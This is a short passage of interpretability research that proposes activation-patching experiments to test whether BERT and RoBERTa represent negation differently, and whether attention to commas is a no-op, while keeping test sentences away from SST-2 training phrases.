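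The same method could explain why BERT fails on final negations and RoBERTa usually doesn't. The donor could be "The film looked bad, but it was not" and the recipient "The film looked bad, and it really was". If the negation changes the vector at "bad" in RoBERTa but not in BERT, copying that vector should affect only RoBERTa's prediction. If copying it affects both models' predictions, BERT has represented the negation and loses it later, as Llama often does. Restricting attention in BERT's last layers, as Zhou and colleagues did in Llama, would then show whether those layers cause the error.

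Tigges and colleagues compare commas in decoders to BERT's [CLS] token, but BERT's own attention to punctuation may be a no-op. Patching the comma's vector in these sentences would test this, because it should change nothing if the attention is a no-op.

The test sentences should avoid phrases from SST-2's training set. A classifier that had memorised "not bad" as a fixed expression could give the same patching results as one that can apply "not" to any adjective.
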